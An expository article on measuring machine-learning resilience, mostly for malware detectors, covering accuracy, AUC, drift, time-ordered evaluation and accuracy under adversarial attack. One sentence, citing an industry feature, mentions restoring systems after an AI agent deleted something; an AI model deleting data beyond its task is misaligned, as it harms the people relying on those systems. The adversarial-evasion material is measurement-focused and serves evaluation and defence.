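# Resilience metrics for machine learning models: measuring performance under attack and over time

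## What accuracy, AUC and resilience mean

Resilience metrics for machine learning measure how much of its performance a model keeps when it is attacked, when its data change over the years, and when something breaks and needs repair. They are meant to supplement the ordinary scores, chiefly accuracy and AUC, which describe performance on a fixed set of test cases. Many of the proposed metrics come from malware detection, which sorts harmful programs from harmless ones, because malware writers keep changing their programs to evade detection.

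### Scores on a test set

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, using rules that a training procedure has fitted to examples with known answers. When there are only two classes, the one of interest (malware, say) is conventionally called positive and the other negative. Most classifiers output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The operator can change this threshold without changing the model. In the spam example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for developers, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95.

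To measure how good a classifier is, its developers need cases it has not learned from, so they set aside part of the labelled data as a held-out test set and train the classifier on the rest. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The separation has to be complete, and LORIA's teaching notes, *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, extend it to the tuning of a model's settings. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the test set has in effect trained on it, so the score is no longer a valid estimate of performance on new cases.

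Every answer from a two-class classifier is one of four kinds. For a malware detector, flagged malware is a true positive (TP), missed malware is a false negative (FN), a flagged harmless file is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and an unflagged harmless file is a true negative (TN). Suppose a test set has 1,000 files, 100 of them malware, and the detector flags 80 of the malware files and 40 of the 900 harmless ones. Then TP = 80, FN = 20, FP = 40 and TN = 860. The usual scores follow from these counts.

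- Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right: $\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{940}{1000} = 0.94$.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: $\frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{120} = 0.67$.
- Recall is the share of positives that the model catches: $\frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: $\frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = 0.73$.

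The accuracy of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because nine in ten files are harmless and a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.90. In a more extreme example from Google, positives make up 1% of the data, so a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. F1 leaves out true negatives, so a large number of easy harmless files cannot inflate it. It also stays close to the lower of precision and recall. When precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

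All four of these scores change when the operator moves the threshold. AUC does not. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, $\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$, at every possible threshold. The same number has a second meaning that is easier to hold on to. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

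where $s$ is the model's score and ties count as half. Take three malicious files with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless files with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a malicious file with a harmless one, and the malicious file scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0, as Google's *Classification* explains.

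AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is useful for comparing models but can hide failures once a model is in use. Halving all five scores in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag none of the files.

### The assumption behind the scores

Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC are calculated on a sample, so they are informative about future cases only if the test cases are drawn independently from the same source as those cases. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, acknowledges that this is a strong assumption but explains that samples from one distribution support no prediction about another unless we know something about how the two are related. Independence matters because five hundred near-copies of one malicious program are much less informative than five hundred unrelated programs, even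 though both add the same number of rows to the test set.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks. In practice, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), this makes the conditions of use part of the claim. A self-driving car's score in certain weather on certain roads applies to those conditions, and any wider conclusion needs more evidence. Attackers, drift and sudden disruptions in particular break the assumption.

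An attacker chooses cases in response to the model rather than drawing them at random. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who slightly modifies malware until the classifier labels it benign. The damage depends on what the attacker can do, so a measurement means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. Calzavara and colleagues write the permitted changes as a set $A(x)$, which contains every altered version of a case $x$ that the attacker can produce. In their illustration, the changes to a case's features may add up to no more than 0.75.

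Other threat models base their limits on the application. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, study software that advises power grid operators. Their deliberate attackers cannot see inside the model and may alter a measurement by at most 10%. This limit comes from earlier work, which found that the grid's error checks miss changes of that size. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which studies language models, measures the attacker's effort as the average number of queries an attack makes to the model before it succeeds.

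Drift is change over time in the data a model meets, or in the relation between the data and the right answers. Write $P$ for the distribution of the training data and $Q$ for that of the cases met in use, with $X$ for a case's features and $Y$ for its true class. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes several patterns, of which three recur constantly:

- Covariate shift: $P(X) \neq Q(X)$ while the rule linking features to classes, $P(Y \mid X)$, holds steady. A new programming framework makes most files look different, but the same features still mark out malware.
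- Label shift: $P(Y) \neq Q(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ holds steady. Malware becomes rarer or commoner but looks the same as before.
- Concept shift: $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. A permission that only fraudulent apps used to request becomes normal in honest banking apps.

Label shift alone can greatly reduce precision. Suppose malware falls from 10% of files to 1%, while the detector from the earlier example still catches 80% of it and flags 40 in every 900 harmless files. Out of 10,000 files, it now raises 80 correct alarms and 440 false ones. Precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15, but accuracy rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95, and the AUC does not change.

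A sudden disruption happens faster than drift and, unlike drift, usually ends. For example, a sensor may fail, or a supplier may change a data format without notice. Dive into Deep Learning warns of models that appear to do very well on test accuracy but "fail catastrophically" when the data suddenly shift. In one of the disturbances that Tjhay and colleagues simulate, a grid measurement drops to zero or takes a wrong value, and stays wrong for half an hour on average. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how long the model takes to get back to normal.

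These conditions overlap in practice. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants have a reason to buy Oxfords. The link between shoes and repayment then weakens, which is drift caused by the model's own deployment. An applicant who changes shoes to get the loan is also close to being an attacker.

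### Robustness, reliability and resilience

Three overlapping terms describe what a model needs under such conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of two of them from an international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) makes robustness testable by asking for two things to be specified in advance: the range of changes to the input, and the tolerance below which performance must not fall. A tool that supports clinical decisions gets a tighter tolerance than a spam filter.

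Tjhay and colleagues use "resilience" to emphasize recovery. By their definition, a model whose performance never drops is robust, while one whose performance drops sharply but recovers within the hour is resilient without being especially robust. This usage is far from universal. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) calls tolerance of random noise "reliability" and resistance to deliberate attack "resilience", treats both as parts of robustness, and complains that the literature often conflates the two. Tjhay and colleagues would classify Pejo's measure of resilience as a measure of robustness.

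NIST's definition of secure and resilient AI systems covers both ideas. Systems are resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or ...", or if they can keep functioning through change and, where they must degrade, do so safely and gracefully. They are secure if their protections against unauthorized access and use maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST also describes resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event, and treats it as one part of security. (NIST is revising the framework that contains these passages.) NIST gives no formula for any of these properties. Tjhay and colleagues make a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which in their reading highlights robustness but offers no method for quantifying it or for addressing resilience.

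Researchers who do attach a number to resilience use the word in at least four senses:

- Accuracy under a chosen attack: Pejo and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* both test how well a model's answers hold up on cases that a particular attack has altered.
- Performance over all test sets near the given one: Calzavara and colleagues count a case only if the model gets it right and no permitted attack can change the model's answer on that case or on any close neighbour that might have turned up in its place.
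- The gap between ordinary and attacked performance: Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, a benchmark for language models, take the rate of safe answers in ordinary use and subtract the rate under attack.
- Recovery after a fall: Tjhay and colleagues, and likewise *RESMETRIC* (2025), follow performance through time and measure how far it dips and how it climbs back.

Which of two models counts as more resilient can depend on the sense of resilience used. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, illustrates its gap with a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack. That model scores 0.60 on performance under attack, where higher is better, and 20 percentage points on the gap, where lower is better. A model that drops from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap, at 5 points, but performs worse under attack.

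Calzavara and colleagues propose the sense of resilience that depends least on which test set happens to be used. In their illustration, a classifier is correct, and stays correct under attack, on 0.7 of the cases in one test set but only 0.4 in another, although the two sets differ by tiny amounts and represent the same data equally well. Its resilience is 0.4 on both. Robustness adds a condition to accuracy, and resilience in this sense adds another, so on the same test set resilience can never exceed robustness, and robustness can never exceed accuracy. This sense ignores time, so a model that stays down for a month can get the same value as one that recovers in an hour. A broad definition has to cover all four senses: resilience is how far a model keeps its performance under attack and drift and regains it after a disruption.

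Outside research, people use "resilience" even more loosely. ITPro's 2026 feature *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a meaning. To a backup team, it meant restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something; to a governance team, proof for regulators; and to an infrastructure team, not being exposed to a single model's outages and prices. Several of the people quoted work for companies that sell security products, so the feature is better evidence that usage is inconsistent than of how the word should be defined.

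### Three invented detectors

Suppose a company is choosing between three malware detectors, A, B and C, and has tested them all on the same held-out files.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 test files, B makes 70 and C makes 80. A also ranks files best, placing a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99 times in 100. Based on these figures, the company should buy A, as long as next year's files come from the same source as the test set and nobody is trying to get past the detector.

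## Why a score on fixed test data can mislead about deployment

The case for detector A depends on stable data and the absence of attackers, and malware detection rarely offers either. The argument against choosing on test scores alone has three premises:

1. A test score estimates performance on the source of the test data.
2. Deployed models meet other data.
3. The difference is large enough to change which model one should choose.

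If all three are true, accuracy and AUC can't settle the choice between A, B and C. Few people dispute that a score applies to the source of its test data, or that deployed models receive other data. They disagree about whether this affects the choice of model, because every candidate could lose ten points in deployment and the winner on the test set would still be the one to buy.

### What a test score estimates

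According to *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a small test error certifies future performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Even label shift, where only the share of positives changes, is enough to make some scores wrong.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of positives and raises a false alarm on 2% of negatives. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of positives. Then

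$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = r\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi).$$

| Share of positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.965 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.977 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.980 |

In the bottom row, 100 of the 10,000 files are malicious. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags 198 harmless files, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Accuracy still rises, because the detector is right on 98% of harmless files and only 95% of malicious ones, and almost all the files are now harmless. The AUC is the same in every row because it does not depend on the proportion of malicious files.

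The arithmetic assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the mix changes. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested this on real Android apps in *TESSERACT*. They kept the malware in their test set fixed and removed harmless apps at random until 90% of the remaining apps were malicious. Recall barely changed and precision rose, as the formula predicts. The F1 score of one version of Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were.

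A test set needs a realistic share of malware, which is hard to determine. Kan and colleagues collected estimates for Android that ranged from 6% to 16.3% and settled on 10%. For desktop software downloads, they cite work in which most of the web addresses were malicious. Some published results have used unrealistic shares. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), the original version of Kan and colleagues' study, reports that the MaMaDroid detector's headline F1 of 0.99 came from a setting with 86% malware.

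A score can be a poor estimate of performance even on new data from the same source, if the sample is small and the developer has used it to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Scores on the validation data used to choose settings significantly overestimated final test performance and sometimes favored the wrong settings. The likely cause was a shortage of minority-group examples. When a validation set holds only two examples from a minority group, a long search over settings may well find a model that gets both right by luck.

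### Detectors tested on later files

The best-known experiment on how malware detectors perform over time is now dated. Kan and colleagues used 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, which probably made the task easier than detecting malware in practice.

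The tests covered two malware detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Drebin draws a linear boundary between malware and harmless apps, based on features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network.

Earlier studies had mostly scored such detectors using random splits or cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. This is sound if all the data come from one unchanging source. But malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split puts some members of almost every family into the training data, whereas a deployed detector will encounter families that did not exist when it was trained.

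Kan and colleagues therefore set three rules for a fair split:

- Every training app must be older than every test app. Otherwise the detector learns from the future.
- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same window of time. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognizing old programming interfaces.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild.

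The table gives F1 with 10% malware in both the training and the test data.

| Experiment | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules: train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Under realistic conditions, F1 fell by almost half for Drebin and by more than half for DeepDrebin. Missed malware accounted for most of the drop. Over the four test years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms.

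Kan and colleagues expected mismatched periods to distort the results. In the 2018 study, the mismatch inflated Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77, but on the larger dataset it lowered Drebin's score below its realistic level. Violating the rule evidently distorts a score in an unpredictable direction.

Kan and colleagues repeated the time-ordered test on Windows programs and PDF files and found much less drift than with Android apps. The Windows detector's recall did drop at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 portion. The PDF detector was stable, but its test covered only ten weeks in 2012. The loss of half the F1 was measured on Android apps in one five-year period, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the typical loss after deployment.

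A score on fixed test data can also lead someone to choose the wrong detector. In the 2018 study, Pendlebury and colleagues compared Drebin, MaMaDroid and the neural network that later appears as DeepDrebin. MaMaDroid's best published F1 score was the highest of the three. With a realistic share of malware, cross-validation put Drebin and the neural network roughly level, with MaMaDroid behind. With all three rules in force, the neural network did best over two years, with an AUT (F1 averaged over time) of 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

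The neural network's lead did not last either. Drebin was better for the first few months, and the two finished at 0.50 and 0.49 when Kan and colleagues extended the test to four years. Which one to buy depends on how long the buyer plans to run it without retraining, and a score from a random split does not show how performance changes over that time.

### Detectors tested on other collections

Deployment data can differ from test data in ways other than time. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained Windows malware detectors on one group of public collections and tested them on others. They trained some detectors on two collections, EMBER and BODMAS, and others on those two plus ERMDS, which consists largely of files disguised to evade detection. All the collections describe a file by the same 2,381 features, so a detector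 trained on one can process files from any other.

In both groups, the best detector on held-out files was a LightGBM model, which combines many small decision trees. The table shows each model's AUC and the share of malware it catches at a threshold where it also flags 1% of harmless files.

| Test files | AUC, trained without ERMDS | Malware caught | AUC, trained with ERMDS | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
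| Held out from the training collections | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.998 | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM (threats found in 2022) | 0.998 | 96.3% | 0.998 | 96.0% |
| INFERNO (attack tools built by security testers) | 0.977 | 86.5% | 0.984 | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M (a large industry collection) | 0.949 | 35.5% | 0.654 | 6.0% |

The two models differ in AUC by only 0.0002 on held-out files, too little to justify choosing one over the other, but by almost 0.3 on SOREL-20M. The larger gap arose because one model was trained on extra data, which lowered its performance on this collection. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the disguised files in ERMDS are distributed differently from those in the other collections.

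The detectors' sharp drop in performance on SOREL-20M must have more to do with how and where its creators collected the files than with the files' age. SOREL-20M covers 2017 to 2019, which falls within the span of the training data. The TRITIUM files are newer than anything in EMBER or BODMAS, yet the detectors handle them almost as well as held-out files.

The detector in the SOREL-20M row has an AUC of 0.949 but misses nearly two thirds of the malware at a 1% false alarm rate. AUC can be high despite this because it averages over every possible threshold, including many with more false alarms than any operator would accept.

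F1 can mislead as well. Tested on ERMDS without having trained on it, the LightGBM model got an F1 of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.55, which is close to guessing. One way to get both numbers is to flag nearly everything in a test set that is mostly malware. If 72% of files are malicious, a detector that flags all of them has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84. (This fits the class counts that Vieira and colleagues give for ERMDS if the larger class is malware, although their table lists malware as the smaller one.)

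The best model seems to have changed from one collection to another. On SOREL-20M, a different tree-based model caught 54.6% of malware at the 1% false alarm rate, compared with 35.5% for the LightGBM model that did best on held-out files. But Vieira and colleagues picked that tree-based model from 24 after seeing results on the external files, so some of its lead may be luck. The gap between the two LightGBM models is stronger evidence, because both were picked based on their results on held-out files.

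In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for such failures. They found that malware benchmarks often overvalue complex models and that a few dominant features bias classification across datasets. They examined EMBER's features in particular and argued for comparing models with very simple baselines such as 1R, a rule that uses a single feature. When one feature accounts for most of a detector's score, the score will transfer to a new collection only if that feature means the same thing there.

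### Accuracy on the line

These reversals would be unusual if all models' scores normally fell together, as they often do for images. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. For each task, they plotted every model's accuracy on familiar test data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on familiar data was enough to predict its accuracy on shifted data.

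The fit was tight. Its $R^2$, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line, was 0.995 for 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a re-collected version of the larger ImageNet. The task closest to drift used satellite images. The 162 models in that task were trained on pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, and the $R^2$ was 0.984. Longer training, more training data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

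The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve: 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 about 2. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b.$$

If the three invented detectors lie on this line with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, A's accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.91, B's from 0.93 to 0.85, and C's from 0.92 to 0.84. The test scores overstated their accuracy in deployment, but the ranking is unchanged, with A still the best. A buyer who only wanted the right ranking would not have needed deployment data.

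This is the best reason to think that ordinary scores might suffice, but Miller and colleagues found exceptions. One task was to spot tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not represented in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. Models first trained on another dataset sometimes followed a different line.

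That last exception applies to the malware results. The line describes models that share training data, and Vieira and colleagues' two LightGBM models did not, so their divergence on SOREL-20M doesn't contradict it. But the divergence does show that the line is little help to a buyer comparing products from vendors who each train on their own files.

### When higher accuracy predicts worse results

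Later critics argue that the line can hide failures even where it fits well. Their main concern is spurious correlation, a link in the training data that helps a model on familiar data but misleads it elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

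Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks rarely show a reversal partly because of which shifts researchers chose to study. They derive conditions under which a shift tests whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and show that under those conditions there should not be a strong positive relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Most popular benchmarks have one, which suggests that their shifts leave the harmful correlations largely intact.

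Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per task and recorded which examples in the shifted test sets each model got right. They then searched for the subset of these examples on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar data. To guard against chance patterns, they confirmed each subset on models not used in the search.

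The clearest case is chest X-rays, where models trained on scans from several hospital systems had to identify which scans from another system showed a medical finding. Across all 71,433 scans from the new system, the correlation between the models' accuracy there and their accuracy on scans from the training hospitals was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. In other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

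A model can score lower than another on three quarters of the data and still score higher overall. Suppose model Y beats model X on familiar data. On 75% of the shifted cases, X scores 0.80 and Y scores 0.78. On the remaining 25%, X scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.80. Overall, X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.785, because Y's 0.40 lead on the smaller group outweighs its 0.02 deficit on the larger one.

The search was designed to find subsets where the strong positive correlation fails, so finding some is weaker evidence than finding them in a random sample would be. Random subsets kept the correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples showed hardly any correlation, which makes it unlikely that the search merely picked out hard or mislabelled cases.

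Some of the publicity overstates the result. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the study's threshold for a negative relation. Even the −0.60 for chest X-rays describes a tendency across many models and does not establish that the best one on average came last. The positive relation over all patients is still the relevant one for anyone who cares only about average accuracy at the new hospital. The subsets matter if the mix of cases may change again or if the model must not do badly for certain groups.

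*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared image classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently, and measured how well they detected inputs unlike anything in their training data. Up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the standard version, more accurate models were also better at detection. Above that level, accuracy and detection were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

### Does the line hold under attack?

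Miller and colleagues tested models on re-collected datasets, on different benchmarks, on images with artificial distortions such as fog, and on data from other places or times. None of these shifts involved an opponent who knew the model, and Salaudeen and colleagues' datasets contain no attacks either, so neither study shows that a score on fixed test data predicts performance under attack.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the line to break. Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case with two equally common classes, whose members scatter around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Now let the shift move $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$.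 Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term gives the line. The second depends on the angle between the model's weights and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a random shift direction is almost perpendicular to any given model's weights, so the second term nearly vanishes and all models stay on the line.

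An attacker who knows the weights can point $\Delta$ directly against them. With the values from Miller and colleagues' simulation ($\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 100{,}000$) and with $\sigma = 1$, the second term is smaller than 0.005 in absolute value with 95% probability for a random direction, but it is −0.5 for the attacker's direction. If detector A were such a classifier, its accuracy would fall to 0.79 instead of 0.91. Detector B would stay at about 0.85 if its weights pointed in an unrelated direction, and would become the better choice.

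Real attacks differ from this one, which moves a whole class at once, but the same reasoning applies. The line depends on a shift unrelated to the models being compared. Malware writers test their files against detectors and keep the ones that get through, so even the gradual drift in malware is partly a response to the models. Malware is therefore unlikely to show the kind of regularity that Miller and colleagues found in photographs.

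Whether the model with the best test score is also the best one to deploy therefore depends on the setting. It often is for image classifiers that share their training data and face a mild shift with no opponent. Deployment did change the best choice in the malware comparisons, although those cover only a handful of detectors, and there is good reason to expect the same under attack.

### What accuracy and AUC remain good for

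A held-out score is the right measure when conditions are stable. Kan and colleagues still regard cross-validation as useful for preventing overfitting and for estimating how a detector would perform without drift. Pendlebury and colleagues add that even this estimate requires data with a realistic share of malware, and with harmless and malicious files from the same period.

AUC is a good early check on whether a model has learned anything from its features, and Vieira and colleagues use it that way. For performance in real environments, where malware is a small share of files, they use the share of malware caught at a fixed false alarm rate. A detector with an AUC near 0.5 has no good threshold, but a high AUC does not guarantee one at a false alarm rate the operator can accept.

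Ordinary scores are also the baseline for measuring any loss. Drebin's 0.47 on later apps shows a decline only when compared with its 0.85 in cross-validation. If a detector had scored 0.47 in both tests, its developers would need better features or a better model, and monthly retraining would waste money.

A buyer can correct some scores for a known change in the data. If only the share of positives differs in deployment, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and precision can be recalculated for the new share. At one threshold, Vieira and colleagues' first LightGBM model catches 97.5% of held-out malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless files. At a stricter threshold, it catches 91.3% with false alarms on 0.1%. Where 1% of files are malicious, precision is 0.50 at the first threshold and 0.90 at the stricter one. The model's AUC is 0.998 whichever threshold is used, so it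 can't help the operator choose between them.

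## Performance under attack

Of the three detectors, A is the most accurate on held-out files but the least accurate once an attacker can alter them. Its accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.40, while B's falls from 0.93 to 0.70 and C's from 0.92 to 0.80. A buyer who expects attacks would choose C. How far to trust that choice depends on what the attacker was allowed to do, how the tester counted the results, and whether a better attack exists.

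### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack gives a model a point for a test case only if it is right on the original and on every altered version that the attacker may produce. With $A(x)$ again standing for the set of permitted versions, including $x$ itself,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{z\in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[g(z)=y_i]$$

where $g(z)$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the true class, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The measure averages over test cases but takes the worst result within each case. If a case has a thousand permitted versions and the model is right on 999 of them, it scores 0 for that case.

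Counting an input as a failure when only one of a thousand altered versions fools the model is right for an attacker who searches for that version, but harsh if the changes are random. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, measures probabilistic robustness instead. If all thousand versions were equally likely, the same input would score 0.999.

Three kinds of limit on the permitted changes are common. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each feature, an $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered cases, and an $\ell_0$ limit caps the number of features that change. Results under different limits are not comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten image classifiers. A score under one limit can therefore greatly overstate how well a model resists an attacker who can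 choose among several.

In malware detection, the attacker usually has no reason to alter harmless files. If malware makes up 10% of the test set and only malware changes, an attack that always succeeds does not change the results on the other 90%. A detector that is right on 98% of harmless files would have an accuracy of 0.88 while catching no malware. Recall on altered malware is more useful than accuracy here. The figures for A, B and C assume that the attacker may alter any file.

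### The denominator of the attack success rate

Many studies report the attack success rate instead of accuracy under attack. Some calculate it over all test cases. For example, Codesota's results page *RobustBench CIFAR-10 Linf (AutoAttack)* defines it as 100 minus accuracy under attack. Others count only cases that the model classified correctly before the attack, since a case it already gets wrong needs no attack. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified case.

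| Detector | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate, all cases | Attack success rate, correctly classified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

For detector A, the last column is $(0.97-0.40)/0.97 = 0.59$. The two rates are close for A because it makes few mistakes without an attack, but they differ more for weaker models. Suppose an attack reduces a fourth detector's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40. Over all cases, its attack success rate is 0.60, the same as A's, although the attack lowers its accuracy by only ten percentage points. Over correctly classified cases, the rate is 0.20, which makes it look better than B even though B classifies far more of the attacked files correctly.

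A third way to calculate an attack's success rate is to count only malware. Usama and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes fooled a 97% accurate malware detector "with 0.85 probability". If the 0.85 applies to all correctly classified files, accuracy under attack is about 0.15. If the attacker alters only malware, and malware makes up a tenth of the files, accuracy is about 0.89. A success rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its denominator.

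### Attack strength

The measures so far fix a limit on the attacker and record what happens there. Another approach is to find, for each case, the smallest change that gives the attacker a wrong answer:

$$\rho(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : g(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size and $y$ is the true class. A case that the model already gets wrong has $\rho = 0$. According to McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, the average of these distances is one of the original definitions of adversarial robustness.

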